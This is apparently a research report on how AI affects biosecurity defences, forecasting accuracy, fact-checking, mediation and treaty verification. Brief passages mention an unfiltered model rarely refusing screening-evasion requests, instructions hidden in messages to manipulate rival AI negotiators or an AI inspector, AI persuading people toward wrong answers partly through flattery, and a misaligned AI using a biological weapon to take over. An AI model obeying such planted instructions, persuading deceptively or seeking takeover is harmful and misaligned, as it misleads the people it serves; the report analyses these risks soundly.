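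AI design tools have produced altered versions of a known toxin that standard screening missed and that software predicted would still work. It also matters whether AI models refuse requests about evading screening. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its outer layer of filters, rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

Pathogen surveillance means looking for new diseases before doctors notice them, for instance by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. AI helps flag sequences that match nothing in existing databases, as those of an engineered pathogen might not. Someone still has to collect samples in many places every week and pay for the work every year. A pilot can be running in about a year, but national coverage is likely to take several years.

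AI makes almost no difference to the supply of masks and other protective equipment. A government or charity needs factories, warehouses, and a budget for replacing old stock. It also has to buy before an emergency, because everyone orders at once when one begins, as hospitals discovered in 2020. But a good mask works against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet.

Cleaning indoor air, with filters or germ-killing light, shares that advantage and could protect people who don't change their behaviour. It is probably the slowest defence to finish, since each building has its own owner, budget and maintenance staff. But it is useful before every building has it, because a hospital benefits as soon as it installs the equipment.

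Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was very fast by past standards and relied on years of earlier research, yet about 1.5 million people had died by then. AI can shorten the search for a vaccine candidate more easily than it can shorten trials and manufacturing. Broad-spectrum vaccines, which protect against a whole family of viruses, would avoid much of the delay because people could be vaccinated before an attack. Moulange says that several are in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, and suggests giving them first to soldiers and essential workers.

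| Defence | Slowest step | Rough lead time | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Laws in enough countries | Months for a willing company, one to three years for a law | Better recognition of disguised orders, though AI also helps to disguise them |
| Surveillance | Sampling sites and yearly funding | A year for a pilot, several for a country | Spotting unfamiliar sequences |
| Protective equipment | Factory capacity and storage | One to three years | Very little |
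| Air cleaning | Fitting it in many separately owned buildings | Months for one building, many years for most | Very little |
| Vaccines and treatments | Trials and manufacturing | About a year in an emergency with good groundwork, many years for broad-spectrum vaccines | Faster design and selection of candidates |

The lead times in the table are guesses based on each defence's slowest step, and a large budget or a frightened government could shorten most of them. The order of the defences is more reliable than the lead times themselves.

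Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, because physical defences don't improve as fast as computing. That is true of masks and air filters. But attackers also have to work in physical laboratories, as Olvera's interviewees emphasised, so the gap between attackers and defenders may open more slowly than the models' test scores suggest.

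New money is going mostly to the defences that AI can speed up. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of British public funding in October, plus up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Much of the companies' share is computing and model credits, which can't pay for a stockpile of masks. A charity would therefore probably add more by funding protective equipment and air cleaning. An AI team choosing one project could instead work on recognising disguised DNA orders or unfamiliar sequences in wastewater.

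### Should people move from AI to biosecurity?

Ajeya Cotra's October 2025 advice relies on this kind of opportunity. She guessed that the existential risk was roughly 20–30% from AI and roughly 1–3% from biology, but thought that biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. Her examples were pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and sterilisation technology, and she thought moving into biosecurity would suit mechanical engineers and people who get things organised. She also said that biosecurity was not her field and that her estimate of its risk relied partly on others, chiefly her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

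By Cotra's figures, the risk from AI is between 7 and 30 times as large as the biological risk. Her advice can still be right if one more person would remove a correspondingly larger share of the biological risk than of the AI risk. At the middle of each range, 25% and 2%, that share would have to be more than about 12 times as large. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, this would be true if people had put more than about 12 times as much useful work into AI risk as into biological risk. Cotra did not estimate either amount, and the answer may well differ between technical AI safety, which she did not suggest that people leave, and the more general work she had in mind.

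The forecaster Eli Lifland asked what the 1–3% included and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. He also objected that comparing extinction risks leaves out other reasons to work on AI, such as making a good future better, and that it may be wise to work on whatever will most shape the future. Cotra answered that Snyder-Beattie's figures already assumed short timelines. She said the 1–3% probably covered people who misuse AI or have accidents with it, but not a misaligned AI that uses a biological weapon to take over. Since biodefence would also help against such an AI, she thought her comparison, if anything, favoured AI work. She agreed that people moved by Lifland's other reasons should stay in AI, but thought that most generalists in the field were working on takeover and ordinary misuse, which she considered fairly comparable with biological risk.

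David Thorstad doubted the 1–3% itself. He wrote that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology, and that the fears he managed to get people to describe were not very plausible. Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules all known life uses. Human immune systems might fail to recognise them.

That reply gives Thorstad a concrete mechanism, but on a different timetable from the forecast pandemics. Moulange thinks mirror life is at least ten years away, though he and some leading biologists worry that AI could make it possible sooner. The 1–2% a year figure is for viruses, which could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival. Someone who counts only existential risk would have to justify moving to biosecurity this year mostly by the risks of mirror life and AI takeover. The case for moving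 is stronger for someone who also counts a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and they would have more work to do there.

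## How well do AI forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation tools work?

The case for building general tools early depends on how much of the total risk they would remove. Nobody has measured that, but researchers have measured how well the tools do their immediate jobs. AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. They can also change people's minds in conversation, towards the truth or away from it. There is less evidence on negotiation, and AI systems for verifying agreements between rival states are still mostly at the design stage.

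### How to score a forecast

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability that the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged across all the questions. Lower scores are better.

- An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.
- An 80% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$.

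Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. But a low score doesn't prove skill. If one in ten events on a list happens, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with the base rate, using 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

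### Have AI forecasters caught up?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, a lead equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

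AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that chance could explain the remaining difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

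ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system has since ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions.

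Parity on market questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so their similar scores may mostly reflect good use of the price.

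The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the strongest trials found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable over time. The institute planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

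The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more recent comparison. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides the Pros' answers from the bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
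| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment cited Metaculus's Pros as winning every season "by a large margin", but this wasn't true in either season of 2026. Metaculus reports that in spring the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, says that only four did so in summer, and that the remaining gap between the Pro and bot teams was well within chance. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 did worse, scoring −12.1.

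AI systems also compete in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI came third in spring 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that one won for the first time in September. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with one of the companies that build the systems.

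The larger change may be that forecasts become cheaper and faster to get. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An official can ask an AI forecaster twenty versions of a question in an afternoon.

These results also support the objection that companies would build general forecasters anyway. Several start-ups already sell them, and Alexander says that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that the extra software built around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. So a charity that builds another general forecaster is competing for a lead of less than a year.

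### What do the tournaments leave out?

Metaculus's spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. Such questions are settled within months and without dispute, and forecasters can draw on plenty of news and past data. A government planning for a pandemic or a new kind of weapon needs answers to questions that lack most of these features.

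Rare events barely affect a Brier score. Take the two figures from the biosecurity experts, and suppose that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5% but a forecaster says 0.3%. The forecaster has understated the danger fivefold, but the average penalty is only

$$(0.015 - 0.003)^2 = 0.000144,$$

which is less than a hundredth of the 0.017 points that once separated superforecasters from the models. It would take about 1,600 independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors. With one such question a year, we would never find out who was right. The score is working as intended, but an excellent score on ordinary questions could hide a dangerous error about rare ones.

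Researchers can test a system on past questions instead of waiting years for distant events, but then the answers may leak. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims, describes one system that scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecaster median on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Its builders acknowledged possible leakage, which they measured in 1.65% of search results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an archive in which AI agents can research 287 questions. It explains that a fixed set of questions goes stale because the outcomes eventually enter the models' training data. Live questions avoid that problem, but they change each season, so researchers can't easily compare scores over time.

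Forecasters have few precedents for new kinds of event. AI progress is the clearest example, and the most relevant one here. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so the repeated underestimates are much better evidence of a problem with the forecasts than that single miss. Some of the experts Alexander consulted still doubt that there is a problem.

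Relying on other people's forecasts is also harder when an event is new, because there may be no market to consult. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, described by Good Judgment, an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Skilled people can sometimes forecast better than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its forecasters a score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101 (lower is better), though it covers only 16 races and assumes the result in one that was still undecided.

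Policy questions are harder still, because a government wants to know what will happen *if* it acts. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to close borders when an outbreak is already bad, so deaths may be higher in the cases where they close them, even if closing them saves lives. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do in the real world. Nobody knows how well skill at the game carries over to real policy questions.

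Scenario planning is one of the tools Forethought sketched for such decisions. The user describes a situation and a possible action. The software simulates how each important actor would respond, while a separate AI model, the "game master", judges the combined effect of their choices. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a big difference. Forethought thinks a basic version is feasible now, but warns that a bias in the game master would distort every run, and that a coherent story about 2030 is hard to tell apart from a good forecast. The tool may be most useful for showing planners possibilities they had missed.

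### Do AI fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate?

Conversations with AI can correct firmly held false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model and rated their confidence again. Earlier experiments with the same method had found unusually large drops in confidence, of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The new experiments tested what produced the drop by removing possible causes one at a time.

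The effect survived when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. They also had a control group discuss something else, such as cats and dogs, which let them rule out extreme ratings simply drifting back towards the middle as the explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could persuade others about as well as the AI if they had the same evidence to hand. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so these two experiments don't show how long the change lasted.

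In that study the AI argued for the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI that argued for wrong answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. The model was always right for some participants, always wrong for others, and right half the time for a third group.

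People learned to discount bad advice only when they got feedback. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The researchers did not treat this difference as meaningful. Arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only when people were already confident in their own answers. In another of the experiments, which included feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

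A simple formula shows what this means for a fact-checking tool. Suppose a person gets a two-choice question right with probability $h$ and the tool gets it right with probability $a$. When they disagree, the person switches to the tool's answer with probability $s$, whether or not the tool is right. The person gains when they were wrong and the tool was right, and loses in the opposite case. If their errors are independent, the change in the person's accuracy is

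$$s\,[(1-h)a - h(1-a)] = s(a - h).$$

If people switch to the tool's answer 45% of the time when they disagree with it, a tool that is right 90% of the time raises the accuracy of someone guessing at random from 50% to about 68%. The same tool lowers the accuracy of a specialist who is right 95% of the time to just under 93%, though a specialist would probably switch less often, which would reduce the harm. On a new or disputed subject, nobody knows whether the tool is more accurate than the person using it, and therefore whether it helps.

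In an older experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its advice did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by people did improve it. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed the headline more. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the formula suggests that the remaining ones will still mislead people.

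Many people already use AI to check claims, even though evidence of how well it works is limited. *@Grok Is This True?* counts about 1.67 million English-language requests on X between February and September 2025 in which users asked one of two AI bots to check a claim. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). Matching them is a low bar, though, because professionals who disagree this often can't provide a firm standard of truth.

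X also lets AI systems write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find them helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer there for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but AI writers could start only after users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

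The ratings show that people on both sides accept the notes, but not whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) emphasises that human raters still decide which notes appear. This gives the system a check that a private conversation with a chatbot lacks.

Forethought has sketched a tool that would go beyond checking single claims and automate investigative work. A reader who clicked on a company's announcement would get a page on who stands to gain, what the company may be hiding and which explanations the public evidence supports. Forethought notes that plausible theories are easy to generate and sometimes impossible to settle from public information. Given the results from Jones and colleagues, this looks like the sketch's most serious difficulty, because readers who never learn which theories were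 right may trust a good system and a bad one about equally.

### Can AI help people agree?

An early experiment, reported in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), used AI to improve the tone of online political conversations. A model suggested rewordings, which people could accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and strengthened people's commitment to treating opponents fairly in a democracy. The experiment was not designed to produce agreements.

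The best-known study of AI mediation, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views also moved closer together during the process.

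The 56% to 44% preference for the AI over the human mediator is a modest advantage, but an AI that only matched a human mediator would still be useful because it can serve thousands of groups at once. The larger limitation is that participants had nothing to lose, since they were agreeing on the wording of an opinion and did not have to give up territory, money or a weapons programme.

Li and Bakker's experiment on X tested the same idea in a public setting, and Michiel Bakker worked on both studies. In each, the AI writes something that people who disagree can accept. The 42,521 raters in the field test were using the site for their own reasons, which makes the test more realistic than a paid study. But endorsing a correction to somebody else's post is very different from making a concession.

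*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. The researchers recorded whether each pair reached a deal, how much value the deal created and how the two sides divided it. Negotiators with a warm style did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some participants told their negotiators to use tricks that don't work on people, such as hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the other side's model.

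A negotiation tool that helps one side claim more value, rather than helping both sides create it, can make conflict more likely. In the territorial dispute described earlier, state A expects 50 from a war, and any division that gives it between 50 and 70 suits both states. A's delegate could settle for 60 at once, or hold out for 70 and risk a breakdown that leads to war. If the probability of breakdown is $q$, holding out is worth $70(1-q) + 50q$ to A, which is more than 60 whenever $q$ is below one half. A delegate that maximises A's expected gain would therefore accept a risk of war of up to one half. A state that buys a better negotiator for itself may thus make agreement less likely. The project that most clearly reduces risk is a mediator that both sides trust, or a delegate whose users tell it to give heavy weight to avoiding breakdown.

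Persuasion causes a similar difficulty. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two AI models changed British adults' political opinions by 41% and 52% more than a fixed message from the same model. A mediator with that ability could persuade a party to accept bad terms. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a pleasant mediator may still be unfair.

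### Can AI check that parties keep an agreement?

Vaintrob's AI inspector would let one state check another's compliance without seeing its records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. AI models can read records and search code, as the work on Firefox showed, but those abilities alone would not be enough for the inspector.

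The state under inspection controls the records and has a strong incentive to deceive the inspector. It might hide instructions for the model in a file, as some competitors did to each other's negotiators. It might also leave incriminating computers out of the records, which careful reading would not reveal. Both states would have to trust that the model has no secret loyalties and that nobody can recover what it saw.

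An AI inspector's errors would do harm even if nobody tried to fool it. Suppose that 5% of sites break the rules and that the inspector judges 95% of both compliant and non-compliant sites correctly. In 1,000 inspections, it would catch about 48 of the 50 violators but also accuse about 48 innocent sites. Only half of its accusations would be correct, and a false one could wreck the treaty. States would probably use the AI to decide where to send human inspectors. That would be valuable, but it would give up some of the secrecy that makes the idea attractive.

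### Why do checkable tools improve fastest?

Forecasting has advanced furthest, partly because developers can score a system on every question that resolves. They can generate thousands of questions and use the scores to compare two versions of a system and keep the better one, or to train the system. Attackers' AI systems benefit from the same kind of clear feedback, as Chismon argued.

Fact-checkers get weaker feedback, since professionals disagree and users rarely find out who was right. Developers can measure immediately whether a chatbot has persuaded someone, but they need independent evidence to check whether the claim was true. Forethought made this point in 2024, and it implies that ordinary commercial improvement could make AI more persuasive faster than it makes people better informed. Mediators quickly learn whether the parties will sign, but may not know for years whether the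 agreement was wise or will last. Inspectors may never learn of their failures, because states that cheat successfully keep it secret.

When real cases lack known answers, researchers can sometimes create test cases that have them, as in the Freeciv experiments on causal forecasts. To test AI verification, they could set up a data centre, have one team hide violations in its records, and measure how many the AI inspector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how much secret information it leaks. Few customers would pay for such a test today, so it looks like a better project than another forecaster for a team that wants to work on general tools.

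| Tool | Shown | Only sketched | Untested in this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Rough parity with top human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers | Scenario planning from hundreds of simulated runs | Accuracy on rare or distant catastrophes |
| Fact-checking and sensemaking | Factual conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs; people often follow wrong advice when they get no feedback; raters find AI-written notes helpful | A click-through analysis of the motives behind any announcement | Whether Community Notes by AI make readers' beliefs more accurate |
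| Mediation and bargaining | A modest preference for AI-written group statements; AI agents can strike deals in simulated bargaining | AI delegates that search for treaty terms on behalf of states | Lasting agreements between hostile parties with a lot to lose |
| Verification | AI models can read records and search code | An inspector that reports one answer and is then reset | Performance against a state that is trying to cheat |

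## Do better forecasts and agreements change decisions in time?

An accurate forecast reduces risk only if someone with power sees it before deciding, believes it and acts differently because of it. An agreement helps only if the parties sign it and keep it. Decisions go wrong for several reasons, and a tool that helps with one may do nothing for another.

### Ignorance, inaction and distrust

Epistemic tools are meant to help when leaders don't know enough to decide well. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) traces much of the disagreement to what Japan alone knew, including how far a decade of reform and training had improved its army. But most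 European observers shared Russia's view, so a forecaster that relied on published opinion would probably have repeated the mistake. Britain judged Japan's strength more accurately because, as Japan's ally, it could observe more.

In other cases people get the warning and don't act on it. 80,000 Hours cites the ineffective response to early COVID-19 warnings as one example. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain went into lockdown on 23 March, 53 days later. If infections double every three or four days, a week's delay multiplies them by three to five. Taiwan, which had learned from the 2003 SARS outbreak, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. A good forecaster might have reduced the uncertainty British ministers faced in February. But by March they had watched hospitals fill up in northern Italy, so a lack of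 information was probably not the main problem.

Better forecasting does little to reduce this kind of delay. Preparation helps more, because it makes acting easier. A government could stockpile masks, for example, or agree in advance to release emergency money once the forecast risk passes a set level. AI could help draft such a rule, but ministers would still have to adopt it and not override it.

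In July 1914, distrust made it hard for governments to warn each other credibly. On 18 July, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not accept Austro-Hungarian threats against Serbia. The warning hardly changed German leaders' minds because, as Fearon explains, they knew that Russia had reason to sound determined whether or not it was. The German chancellor feared that Britain and France would likewise take Germany's warnings for a bluff. A forecaster reading the same statements would also have had difficulty telling which were sincere. Coordination tools are meant to address distrust by letting one party check what another says or does.

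### When does a forecast change a decision?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 100, and that precautions cost 10 and always work. An official who wants to keep the expected total cost down should act when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the official believes the chance is 3% and it is really 8%, a perfect forecast corrects the belief but doesn't change the decision. If the chance is really 30%, the forecast leads the official to take precautions, which cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of 30. But if the official also expects blame for a false alarm, and so treats the precautions as costing 40, the threshold rises to 40% and the official doesn't act even on an accurate 30% forecast.

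The comparison between general tools and threat-specific defences depends heavily on how often officials consult a tool in time and act on it. Suppose that misjudgement causes half of all the risk, that officials consult the tool in time in half of those cases, and that they change course and avoid the disaster in half of those. The tool then removes an eighth of the risk. If officials consult an equally accurate tool in only one case in five, and act on it in one in five of those, it removes 2%. With the total risk of 20% assumed earlier, the tool removes 2.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, compared with two points for a defence that halves one of five equal dangers.

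### What did governments do with forecasting platforms?

The United States has experimented with forecasting platforms for more than a decade. Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) describes a public prediction market where people bet play money on events such as elections and wars. The intelligence agencies also ran their own market. Yet they had still not made such forecasts a systematic part of their reporting when Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). The interviews suggested that the reasons were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms could be. Lawfare adds that some officials feared forecasting would damage their careers or upset the standing of subject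 experts.

Some of the reluctance may have been reasonable. One study found that the intelligence market was significantly more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But to score the reports, five outside analysts had to infer what probability each one implied, after stating their own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel (2019) disputed the study's conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets*, mwstory reports often meeting leaders who are keen on them and advising most against it, and therefore suspects that forecasters find it flattering to blame bureaucracy.

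Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, says in the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and that a one-point improvement in forecasting accuracy would be worth tens of billions. But that gain depends on leaders being willing to change their plans.

AI removes some of the obstacles. An agency no longer has to recruit hundreds of analysts and keep them interested, and an official can consult a forecaster privately without upsetting the hierarchy. But an official who doesn't want a probability will still ignore it. A commenter on *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* expects AI to do well at writing and answering simple questions, but doubts that it can turn a messy decision into the right conditional questions, and so doubts that it will be used much in live decisions.

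There is little public evidence about how officials used AI advice in 2025 and 2026. The British government let AI search its networks for weaknesses, but staff can check a reported weakness much more easily than advice about a crisis. A forecast can also reach a government's leaders without determining its policy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say that US Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. President Trump has still repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

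### How long is the adoption lag?

| Case | Starting point | Use by the people who mattered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets in US intelligence | Agencies using public platforms by 2014 | Still not systematic in October 2022 | More than eight years |
| US–China talks on AI risk | Unofficial expert dialogue from October 2019 | Governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 | Almost seven years |
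| mRNA vaccines | Technology proven in the mid-2000s | First COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020 | About 15 years |
| Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown | International emergency declared in January 2020 | Lockdown in March 2020 | 53 days |

The second row relies on CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University that had held 14 rounds of the dialogue with the Brookings Institution. The rows measure different things, and the vaccine's 15 years include much of its development. But they suggest that a new way of advising governments takes about five to ten years to become routine. In an emergency, governments can act within weeks or months if what they need already exists.

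This estimate may be too long for AI. People have adopted chatbots much faster than agencies adopted prediction markets, and one minister can start using an AI forecaster tomorrow. The estimate may also be too long because it comes from cases that people remember partly because they were slow.

Even so, the lag matters a great deal if AI advances quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, told Rodriguez and Cox that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, a forecasting tool that is ready today but takes five years to become routine will arrive too late for the most important decisions. If transformative AI arrives around 2038, Ord's median, the tool will be in routine use before then. A team that takes the early date seriously should look for one willing office that already has a decision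 scheduled, and leave the rest of the government for later.

### Why don't rivals just make a deal?

Both sides lose something in a war, so Fearon argues that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders can still fail to reach it because they have reason to hide or exaggerate their own strength and resolve, as they did before the Russo-Japanese War in 1904 and the First World War in 1914. They can also fail because nobody can enforce the settlement. Fearon considers disputes over things that can't be divided as a third explanation, but finds it less convincing.

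An AI mediator could in principle help when negotiators have to keep secrets. Japan could not explain to Russia how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. If both governments had trusted an AI to read their plans in confidence and report only the likely outcome, Russia might have offered more. Forethought lists this kind of confidential processing among the benefits of negotiation tools. But Japan would also have had a reason to give the AI false figures, so someone would still have had to inspect its army.

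The problem of trust is harder. In the territorial dispute described earlier, state A has a 60% chance of winning, a war costs each side 10, and any division that gives A between 50 and 70 suits both. Now suppose that attacking first helps. A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if the division gives it at least $75 - 10 = 65$. B will refrain only if A gets no more than $45 + 10 = 55$. No division satisfies both, although a 60–40 split would leave both better off than a war in which neither struck first, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. In Fearon's notation, no peaceful outcome can hold when

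$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B,$$

where $p_f$ and $p_s$ are A's chances of winning if it strikes first or second, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war.

Verification shrinks the advantage of moving first if inspectors or sensors would reveal preparations for an attack early enough for the other side to respond. If it changes the chances in the formula to 65% and 55%, for example, any division that gives A between 55 and 65 is stable again.

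*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI, and argues that a state might attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence because it could not believe the rival's promises about how it would use it later. Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every stable deal. He finds that leaders did not reason that way even in 1914, and he thinks such advantages mostly make agreement harder by narrowing the range of possible deals.

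### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a deal is "Plan A", the course recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by finding large data centres, whose power use is hard to hide. They then move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can see what the other is running. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Both countries then raise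 a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. They pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if states let them in. According to Astral Codex Ten, remote monitoring would need one to two years of work. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

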